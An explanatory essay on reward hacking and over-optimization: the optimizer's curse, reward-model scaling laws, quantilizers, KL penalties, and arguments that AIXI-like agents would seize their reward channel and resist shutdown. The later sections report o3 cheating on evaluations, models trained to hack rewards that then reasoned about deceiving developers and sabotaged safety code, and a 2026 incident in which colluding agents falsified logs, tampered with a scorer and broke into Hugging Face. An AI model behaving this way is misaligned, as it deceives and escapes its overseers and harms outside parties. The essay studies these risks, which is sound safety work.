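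Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which here means applying the formula above. When every score is equally reliable, the correction halves them all and the same plan still ranks first. When reliability varies, the correction can change the choice. If plan A scores 4 with an error variance of 1, and plan B scores 5 with an error variance of 4, the corrected values are 2 and 1, so A is the better choice. But the correction requires an estimate of each score's reliability. Alex Turner and Garrett Baker, in the 2022 essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, point out that a search over a wide enough space will also find the plans for which that estimate is badly wrong.

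### Errors with heavy tails

Normal distributions make large errors extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, and errors distributed this way can remove the whole benefit of searching. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers the plans that score above some threshold. It proves that as the threshold rises, their average true value falls back to the average of all plans if the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails than true value does. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

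For example, a plan could score 10 because its true value and error are both 5, or because its true value is 0 and its error is 10. With normal errors, the first is about 70 billion times as likely, so high-scoring plans tend to be good. If instead the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, the chance of an error above 10 is one in 1,000, while the chance of a true value and an error both above 5 is less than one in 400 million. Almost every plan that scores 10 is then an ordinary plan with a huge error. Among a million plans, the largest error would be around 100 and the second largest around 80, so differences of one or two in true value would rarely affect which plan scores highest.

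The theorem has a counterpart for errors with light tails. If true value also has no upper limit, the average true value of the high scorers rises without limit. The outcome therefore depends on how heavy the tails of a real grader's errors are. Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence in the scores of two open-source reward models, which are graders trained on people's preferences. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 passages written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would overrate, but the best they found scored only slightly above ordinary text. They concluded that the errors were probably light-tailed, but warned that future graders might differ and that real errors are probably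 not independent of true value.

That last assumption also limits how alarming the theorem is. If the winning plan is no better than an average plan, the search was useless, but the winner is harmless if average plans are harmless. The argmax box leads to disaster only if errors in the scores are correlated with harm, as when a plan scores well because it deceives the person grading it.

### Measuring over-optimization

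Comparing a grader's scores with true value is hard because human judgements are expensive and nobody has a perfect grader. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" grader, in place of humans. The gold grader compared pairs of answers from a language model, and they used 100,000 of these comparisons to train and validate smaller "proxy" graders with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold grader.

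They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n answers and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected, so it is an argmax box with a short list of options. To compare the two methods, they measured how far each had moved from the original model by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of an output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the original, averaged over the outputs that the new policy produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

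For best-of-n there is an exact formula. Let u be the fraction of the model's possible answers that score below a given answer. That answer wins only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, and it could be any of the n samples, so selection multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The best of 1,000 answers is about 5.9 nats from the original model, and the best of 60,000 only about 10 nats.

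As optimization continued, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the original model's gold score is set at zero, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain and β describes the later loss, and both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

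Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and more training data generally helped. A larger language model gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more. For the same improvement, reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n did, as measured by KL divergence. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize.

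The optimizer's curse with normal errors predicts the growing gap between score and true value. It doesn't predict the fall in true value, because in that model true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Unlike independent noise spread evenly over the options, such errors are concentrated among unfamiliar answers, and optimization moves the model toward those answers.

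The argmax box's basic warning thus applies to real systems, and for the same reason: selecting for high scores also selects for the grader's mistakes. The experiment has limits, since the gold grader was itself a model and the language models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. The authors warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could do that.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

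*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same pattern to define reward hacking for best-of-n and similar methods. Reward hacking occurs if, past some threshold, more selection lowers the expected true reward even though the proxy's score and the KL divergence keep rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar decline in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without building a separate grader. The problem evidently persists without a separate grader, because the comparisons still define an imperfect target.

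The largest update of the 2022 experiment is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold grader had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers to choose from. Their theory says that the achievable gain grows roughly as

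√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Data and optimization are each useless without the other. If K is much larger than log M, the model optimizes against details that the data cannot support, and if it is much smaller, the developer wastes data.

The formula fitted the best gold scores closely, although for the smallest proxy it was hard to tell apart from growth proportional to log M. It implies steeply diminishing returns, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40 percent. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the preference labels. Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing a language model's reward resembles using noisy comparisons to pick the best of a series of independent normal draws. That is very nearly the textbook setting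 of the optimizer's curse, so this crude, idealized model captures the early gains better than one might have expected.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead measure success by how often an answer wins a pairwise comparison, which is closer to how developers train and test graders. Best-of-n is still open to reward hacking by this measure, but they give a simple variant that provably eliminates it without losing statistical performance.

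Even slight optimization against a grader can do damage if the grader rewards sounding like a lawyer more than being right. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a legal model's proxy score while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The trained model got 141 answers wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4. Its answers became longer, with more citations and much more legal jargon. In a smaller test early in training, accuracy dropped from 50 to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. Training software often reports that figure per token, so over an answer of several hundred tokens it could add up to a nat or more. Even so, there was no initial improvement like the one in the 2022 curves.

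### "Argmax is a trap"

Turner and Baker argue that searching every possible plan, instead of a short list, is a trap. Their essay describes a mother who could make her son care either about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first the two versions of the boy act alike, but the second looks for plans that score well in his model of his mother's judgement. As he gets cleverer, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans involving the teacher more highly, so he spends more time near the teacher. Eventually he finds a meaningless sequence of scribbles and gestures that makes the model return ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The first boy has no reason to look for such a sequence.

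An exhaustive search has to find these inputs, because they are among the plans it examines and they score highest. A better grader does not obviously help. Even if a group of enhanced humans studied each plan for 5,000 years before grading it, some plan among the enormous number possible would probably impair their minds and cause them to report a huge number. Turner and Baker think the problem would be just as bad if the goal were petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe. The trouble with the outcome pump was the complexity of what people want, but the argmax box fails even with a simple goal, because its search selects for plans that make the grader give too high a score.

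Turner and Baker therefore blame the design, in which the agent's own goal is a high grade. A person choosing among three research directions for next month might underrate one because of a bad mood. This is a mild case of the optimizer's curse, and nobody expects it to be deadly. People don't normally search for whatever thought would most impress them. They draw on habits and experience to come up with a few sensible plans, and they have good reason to avoid thoughts that might corrupt their judgement. The essay's criticism doesn't extend to using a grader to train an agent, and whether training produces agents that want reward is a separate dispute.

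A commenter on the essay doubted that limiting the search is enough. Someone who considers a few plans still picks the best of them, and people regularly talk themselves into dangerous ideologies while sincerely looking for answers. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across such ideas just as often. Turner and Baker's side answered that many of these ideas come from other people who are trying to persuade, and that what matters is how often a careful thinker runs into them. The commenter also feared that an AI using argmax would outcompete one that didn't. Turner and Baker's side replied that exhaustive search wastes effort, because the machine must defend its judgement against every trick its own search turns up.

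The essay is right that exhaustive search is a bad picture of thinking. Current AI agents fit its alternative better, since they mostly plan by generating a few reasonable options. But reinforcement learning is also a search. It may compare only a handful of attempts at a time, but over a long training run it repeatedly strengthens whatever scored well. The falling curves show that this process can find a grader's weaknesses without the model itself searching for them. This doesn't settle whether very hard tasks would force an agent to search widely among plans.

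*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalizes the danger. Its agent knows the environment and picks whatever policy maximizes a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. The paper proves a lower bound on how much information about people's true preferences the proxy must contain for the agent to be safe. In a simple version, one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the agent can bring about any particular outcome in only one environment in a million. The proxy must then contain about 4 million bits of this information to give the agent even a 50 percent chance of ending in a safe outcome, and a comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit.

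The bound is so high because the theorem assumes that outcomes have independent values, so learning about one gives no information about any other. The designers would therefore have to list enough safe outcomes to cover every environment. Real graders generalize, and a grader built from a language model has learned a lot about human preferences from ordinary text. Marklund and colleagues consider a version with groups of similar outcomes and argue that generalizing within groups would not help enough, but they still assume that learning about one group gives no information about another. They also prove a more hopeful result called Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, an agent using a proxy with very little information can do better than one acting with no information, provided that its optimization is limited by the right amount.

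### Replacing argmax with softmax

Another commenter on Turner and Baker's essay dismissed the argmax box as useless for real planning, because estimates of distant consequences are so uncertain that taking the maximum mostly selects noise. The commenter argued that a practical agent would use something like softmax, which chooses options at random but favours those with higher scores. It gives an option with score g a probability proportional to e^(g/T), where the temperature T controls the randomness. The commenter concluded that much of the standard case for worrying about AI rested on a misunderstanding.

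The first commenter replied with a case where the change makes no difference. Imagine an AI with a flawed goal that must either accept shutdown or resist it, and that expects to achieve far more of its goal by resisting. If the gap between the scores is 10 and the temperature is 1, softmax chooses resistance with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.99995

which is argmax for practical purposes. At a temperature of 10 the probability would be only 0.73, but an agent that random would also make many poor choices in its ordinary work.

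Softmax differs more from argmax when the bad option is one among very many. Suppose that a single plan fools the grader and scores 10 points more than each of a million honest plans. Argmax always picks it. Softmax at a temperature of 1 gives it 22,026 times the weight of an honest plan, but with a million honest plans it is chosen only about 2 percent of the time. It would need an advantage of about 14 points to be chosen more than half the time. The reply is therefore correct about choices between a few options with very different scores, such as the shutdown case. But the argument that an optimizer will exploit a rare error depends on argmax, unless the error is large enough to outweigh the number of alternatives.

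### Quantilizers

A quantilizer applies a similar idea but ignores the size of the scores. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed it for cases where a goal leaves out something that matters. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. The designer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people take when doing the task. A quantilizer with parameter q ranks these by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. If the base distribution is human actions and q = 0.1, it picks at random from the best tenth of what people do.

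Discarding all but a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of any remaining action by at most 1/q, which gives the quantilizer its safety guarantee. If people would cause a crash one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will do so at most once in 10,000, however badly the grader overrates crashes. Likewise, if the hidden harm from the base distribution averages k, the quantilizer's averages at most k/q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee when the grader can overrate actions without limit but can underrate them only by a bounded amount. If it can also underrate them without limit, only imitation keeps a guarantee.

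Carey tested quantilizers in three simple video-game environments with deliberately misleading scores. In one, the program was supposed to make a simulated figure hop forward, but its score measured how far the figure leaned. A program that maximized the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers by the true measure in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

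A language model trained on human writing supplies a base distribution, which makes the proposal easier to picture. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from such a model several times and returning the best answer, which is best-of-n again. With one sample, the system is about as safe and as capable as the people it imitates. More samples make it more capable and less safe. Like a quantilizer with q = 1/n, best-of-n can multiply the probability of an answer by at most n.

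This protection is weak for tasks that people rarely accomplish. If one attempt in a billion would solve a problem, a quantilizer that solves it reliably must have a q of around one in a billion, and its guarantee then does not rule out any disaster at least that likely in the base distribution. The protection also weakens over long tasks. An agent that quantilizes each of ten successive actions with q = 0.1 could multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by ten billion. Turner and Baker also ask where the base distribution would come from, because most of the high-scoring plans in a badly chosen one might be bad. A participant in a discussion published by Forethought observed that how to train a quantilizer remains an open problem.

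### Penalties for straying from a trusted model

Developers of language models more often use a penalty. During reinforcement learning, they subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, so the model gains nothing by moving far from its starting point unless the reward is worth it. The policy that maximizes reward minus β times the divergence gives each output a probability proportional to

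(probability under the starting model) × e^(reward/β)

This is softmax with temperature β, weighted by each output's initial probability. An output that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward.

In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the penalty did not improve the model's gold score at a given distance. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers suspected that this depended on their settings. Heavy tails are a more serious problem. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. Such a policy behaves normally almost always but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward. For instance, an output worth a million points that appears once in 1,000 outputs adds 1,000 points to the average. Capping the reward rules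 out such policies.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identified a weakness that remains even with a capped reward. The penalty keeps the agent close to a model that imitates people, but developers want the agent to stay close to the people themselves. Suppose that a person would never do something, but an uncertain imitator gives it a 1 percent probability. An agent that does it 1 percent of the time incurs no penalty, though by the same measure it is infinitely far from the person. Training ensures that the imitator gives reasonable probability to what people do, but the imitator may still give some probability to things they would never do.

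Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that predicts people by Solomonoff induction. For every program that fits the human's past behaviour, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to maximizing reward. Past data cannot distinguish the two programs, because the event has not yet occurred. If describing the event, the reward and the switch takes an extra 30 bits, the second program keeps at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight. Once the event occurs, an agent can adopt the reward-maximizing behaviour while diverging from the imitator by a total of only about 30 bits, or 21 nats, however long it then continues. More training data helps very little. As more simple events occur, the simplest one that has never happened takes longer to describe, but the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function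 that tends to infinity.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. A language model, Mixtral, played the student and also served as the base policy. The agent received more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers set a strict limit on the agent's total divergence from the base policy over the conversation, either 10 or 20 nats, instead of penalizing divergence. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used up most of the 20 nats. After that, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

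A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way. The agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model that imitates it. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the base model to the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time. With the same limit on total divergence, longer conversations contained at least as large a share of silence, even though the average divergence per token was lower. The researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average.

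This confirms part of the theory. The agent found a simple behaviour that people would almost never show but that the imitator had not ruled out, and after an initial penalty it could continue with almost no further penalty. The experiment did not test the claim that behaviour earning close to the maximum reward is generally simple to describe, and a silent teacher is very different from an agent that escapes human control. Mixtral is also not a Solomonoff inductor. But an imitator doesn't need unlimited computing power to fail to rule things out in unfamiliar situations, and a real imitator is even less able to predict what a person would do.

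The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If any hypothesis gives an action zero probability, so does the imitator, and an agent whose divergence from the imitator is limited can't take that action either. When the hypotheses differ, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. If the set includes the true description of the person, an agent that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, even approximately. A limit that rules out everything a person might never do would also rule out some of the unfamiliar solutions that make a very capable AI worth building.

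## AIXI: will a reward maximizer seize its reward signal?

The argmax box can exploit its grader's mistakes but cannot alter the grader, which scores plans from outside the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, receives its score as a reward through the world it acts on. It can therefore raise its score by altering whatever delivers the reward, and theorists concluded long ago that it would do this.

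### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI chooses an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Let h be the history, the full record of actions and percepts so far, and let hae be the same record extended by an action a and a percept e. AIXI then follows this rule:

chosen action = argmax Q(h, a), over all actions a

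Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [reward in e + V(hae)], summed over every possible percept e

V(h) = max Q(h, a), over all actions a, or 0 once the planning horizon is reached

ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q that prints the percepts in h when given the actions in h

The last line is Solomonoff's prior, except that the programs receive AIXI's actions as input, so each program is a hypothesis about how the world responds to what AIXI does. Dividing ξ(hae) by ξ(h) gives ξ(e | h, a), the probability that action a will bring percept e. The second line uses these probabilities to average the immediate reward plus V, the value of everything that can follow if AIXI chooses the best action at every later step until the horizon. The first line picks the action with the highest average.

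Suppose that AIXI can pull a left or a right lever at each step, and that only two programs fit its history, one 20 bits long and the other 22. Their weights are 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻²², which makes their probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Under both programs, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives no reward under the shorter program and a reward of 1 under the longer one. If AIXI plans only one step ahead, it pulls the left lever, because 0.5 is more than the expected reward of 0.2 from the right. If it plans ten steps ahead, pulling left every time has an expected total reward of 5. Trying the right lever first has an expected total of 5.6, because there is a 20 percent chance of ten rewards of 1 and an 80 percent chance of one step with no reward followed by nine rewards of 0.5. AIXI therefore tries the right lever first, even though it assigns an 80 percent probability to getting no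 reward from it.

Yudkowsky (2015) introduces AIXI as a way to build an evil superintelligence with unlimited computing power and a page of Python. He compares it to the perfect rolling sphere of a physics course, an unrealistic object that students must understand before they can handle anything more complicated. The variant AIXItl considers only programs up to length l that run within time t. A computer could run it in principle, but would need an absurd amount of computing power.

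### The argument that AIXI would seize its reward

The formula does not refer to the task the designers wanted done. Ring and Orseau studied the consequences in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) by adding a "delusion box" to the agent's world. The box sits between the rest of the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to change anything that passes through, including the reward. It represents any real shortcut, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers rewards.

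Let p be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it would expect from honest work if the box exists. Setting the box to deliver a constant reward of 1 is worth at least p per step. Ignoring the box is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), even if honest work would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent is therefore certain to use the box once

p > 1 / (2 − r)

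If honest work yields a reward of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds, and if it yields 0.9, the threshold is about 91 percent. These are upper limits, since the calculation assumes that trying to use a box that isn't there yields no reward. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident, but AIXI with an unlucky prior might never explore that much.

They also considered the same box with three other agents. A goal-seeking agent, which recognizes its goal by its observations, programs the box to show it those observations. An agent that seeks to predict its inputs correctly uses the box to feed itself a predictable stream. Only a knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. The problem therefore extends beyond reward maximizers to other agents whose objectives depend only on what their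 inputs look like and that can control those inputs.

An agent that has given itself maximum reward may still be dangerous because, as Ring and Orseau point out, it can still reason and still receives information about the world. They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, where the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that earns nothing, the ideal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code unchanged. It already gets the maximum reward at every step, so it only has to plan for staying as it is.

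Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne made a more general argument in 2022 that doesn't require unlimited computing power. Imagine a robot whose supervisor types a score into a computer after each job. The robot's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that reward is the supervisor's satisfaction, and that reward is the number stored in the computer. The designers hope it will settle on the first. The argument that it will end up acting on the second needs six assumptions:

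1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias toward the hypothesis its designers prefer.
4. It can test the two hypotheses against each other, and the test looks cheap under both.
5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough options can probably manage it.
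6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

The test works like the right-hand lever. The robot changes the number once without satisfying anybody, to see whether it still gets the reward. It does, so its best long-term plan is to control the number and stop people from taking back control. More resources always make that control slightly more secure, so the robot has no reason to stop acquiring them. People lose the contest, by the sixth assumption.

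Cohen has also described agents to which this does not apply. An agent that has only seen chessboards might well be biased toward the simple idea that reward comes from winning at chess. One that plans only a short way ahead may decide the test is not worth running, as AIXI does when it looks one step ahead. An agent that no longer learns from reward can't run the test. This last case includes most language models in ordinary use, because their weights stay fixed after training, although an agent can still learn a good deal about its grader during one long task.

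### The anvil problem

AIXI would also be careless about its own hardware. Every program in its sum receives actions from outside and returns percepts, and V is calculated as if AIXI will always be there to choose the next action. None of its hypotheses represents its actions as the output of a computer inside the world, which a falling anvil could crush. A close approximation of AIXI might therefore drop an anvil on itself to see what reward followed. *Embedded Agency* finds this separation of agent from environment throughout the best current theories of rational agents, which mostly require the agent to be larger than its environment.

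This complicates the reward argument. AIXI would take control of the cable that carries its reward, because the cable is part of the world, but it would see no danger to the processor at the end of the cable. Ring and Orseau's agent guards its code only because they moved the code into the environment. The machine that people worry about pursues reward as AIXI does, but also knows that it has hardware to protect.

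In January 2025 Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, published "Rebuttals for ~all criticisms of AIXI", a title Wyeth later called a drastic overstatement. Wyeth accepted that AIXI is a dualist and that a naive implementation probably couldn't take over the world. But people survived for thousands of years while believing that mind and body were separate, because evolution had given them pain as a crude workaround. Wyeth expects a small change to AIXI to serve a similar purpose. If the agent can observe its own actuators, it can notice when they fail to carry out its choices and learn which events interfere with them.

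Paul Christiano suggested that AIXI would learn physics, conclude that the computer running it determined its actions, and become erratic because its choices no longer seemed to matter. Wyeth replied that the programs in AIXI's sum are given its actions as input, so a program that also explained the actions would be longer for no benefit. Soares objected that AIXI couldn't negotiate with someone able to read its code. Wyeth answered that AIXI is uncomputable, so no code implements it, and that people would negotiate no better with a doctor who was scanning their brains. Wyeth fully conceded the objection about self-improvement, because the original model doesn't cover an agent that rebuilds itself.

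The comparison with human dualists shows that an agent can function with false beliefs about itself if something else keeps it from harm. It is still an open mathematical question whether AIXI needs only a small patch. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter looked for a proof that AIXI fails when it is part of the world it acts on, after Wyeth could find no solid one in the literature. Some of their results support the claim that it fails, and others count against it. None of this affects the argument about reward, which requires only that the agent can reach its reward channel.

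### "Reward is not the optimization target"

AIXI is defined to maximize reward, but neural networks are not. The argument that AIXI would seize its reward signal therefore applies to a neural network only if training makes the network behave like AIXI. In 2022 Alex Turner argued that training generally does not do this, and he summarized the objection as "reward is not the optimization target".

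Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Meanwhile, the network mostly represents the trash and the room, not the button. The robot might later become clever enough to realize that it could press the button itself. But doing so would train it to press buttons, and less trash would reach the bin, so a robot that has come to care about binning trash has a reason to leave the button alone.

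On this view, reward shapes an agent, but the agent need not want it. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Textbook theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume that the agent tries everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Training that selects for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success but few people make that their goal. If reward always comes with a clean floor, training selects just as strongly for agents that want clean floors as for agents that want reward.

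Turner agrees that AIXI itself would seize its reward and kill everyone, but sees no evidence that training brings real systems closer to AIXI.

Cohen answered by imagining an agent dropped into one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it has to treat the score as evidence of what counts as success and then pursue whatever raises it. An agent that has learned to do this in games may find that it works elsewhere. Cohen also rejected the comparison with people, because people have instincts they did not learn from reward, so their lack of interest in maximizing reward is weak evidence about a pure reinforcement learner. One critic replied that a player may chase a high score out of competitiveness, without valuing reward for itself. Cohen thought the motive didn't matter if the behaviour was the same. That is true while the score and the reward rise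 together, but someone who plays for love of the game will not hack the scoreboard, and the dispute is about whether an agent would.

Some systems do search for reward directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The dispute was partly about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which explores a tree of possible moves and uses a neural network to evaluate positions. With enough search, its choices approach perfect play despite the network's errors. Turner replied that most of the program's strength comes from the trained network, not from a search for reward.

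Even if gwern is right about AlphaZero, more search only makes it better at chess. The world it searches contains pieces and squares, with a win as the reward, and no computer whose memory it could alter. A searching agent poses the same danger as AIXI only when its model of the world includes the machinery that delivers its reward. Language models do contain information about such machinery, because their training text describes it.

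Turner has since acknowledged this. The original argument assumed that an agent would form its goals before it had any idea of reward, as children do. A language model already has a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Stories about reward-obsessed machines might also lead a model to behave like them. Turner now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

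### Evidence from trained models

Reward hacking, which is common in current models, fits either view at first glance, but the two views differ in some of their predictions. A planner like AIXI would investigate its grader, exploit it in ways it had never practised, and abandon the task whenever that brought more reward. It would stop cheating once it knew that no reward was at stake. A system that cheats out of a habit learned in training should do so mainly in situations that resemble training, reuse tricks that worked before, and sometimes cheat even when it gains nothing.

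*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on tasks in software development and AI research. When asked to make a program run faster, for example, o3 found the correct answer that the grader had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the timing. METR detected cheating in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and on one of those problems o3 cheated in every run. METR's monitoring was crude and probably missed some cases. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because the tasks were harder or because the model could see the whole scoring function.

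o3 understood what people wanted. After one episode, METR asked it ten times whether its plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. METR also added four different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs, though METR thought it could probably tell the story was contrived.

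o3 received no reward in any of these runs. METR concluded that it had learned to cheat in training and carried the behaviour over to similar tests. Cheating without reward suggests habit but does not prove it, since a planner that mistook the test for training would cheat too. There is better evidence from one programming task, where in many runs o3 wrongly assumed that someone had supplied the answers and wrote code to read them. A careful planner might check for an answer file, but repeatedly assuming that one exists when it doesn't looks like a habit left over from training environments that had one.

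A follow-up, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found that o3 cheated in ten out of ten runs on a similar task. Clearer instructions did not help, but an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced the cheating to three runs in ten. The reward was the same in both versions, so an agent that cared only about reward would have had little reason to change its behavior. However, the sample was small, and there were signs that o3 knew it was being evaluated.

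Two Anthropic experiments bear more directly on Turner's argument. In the earlier one, researchers gave a model increasingly serious loopholes, ending with a chance to rewrite the function that calculated its reward. The model rewrote the function in far fewer than 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as support, and even a minimally competent reward maximizer seems unlikely to pass up the chance so often.

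The later experiment, which Anthropic published in November 2025, tested how else a model changes when it learns to hack rewards. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about deceiving its developers in about half of its answers. When working on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that permitted cheating. The model still cheated on almost every task, but the misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent.

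This is among the clearest results separating the two views. The cheats and the rewards were much the same in both versions, and only the meaning of the cheating differed. If an agent cares only about reward, permission to cheat is irrelevant once cheating earns reward. But if reward strengthens whatever processes produced the behaviour, it matters a great deal whether the agent was following instructions or trying to get away with something. The result is not reassuring about safety, because the model also learned sabotage when it cheated without permission.

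### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first reported that the agents did it to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). Investigators from METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different account of the motive.

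About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they had read about the test and believed that an automated scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they got the answers. They organized large projects to deceive or tamper with this scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' own actions, apparently as small trials of a way to fool the scorer.

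Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, admits in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected a theft of answer keys. Cotra considers the incident more than halfway to a full AI takeover and far more severe than earlier reward hacks, in which a single agent typically edited a test or opened a file it was not supposed to see.

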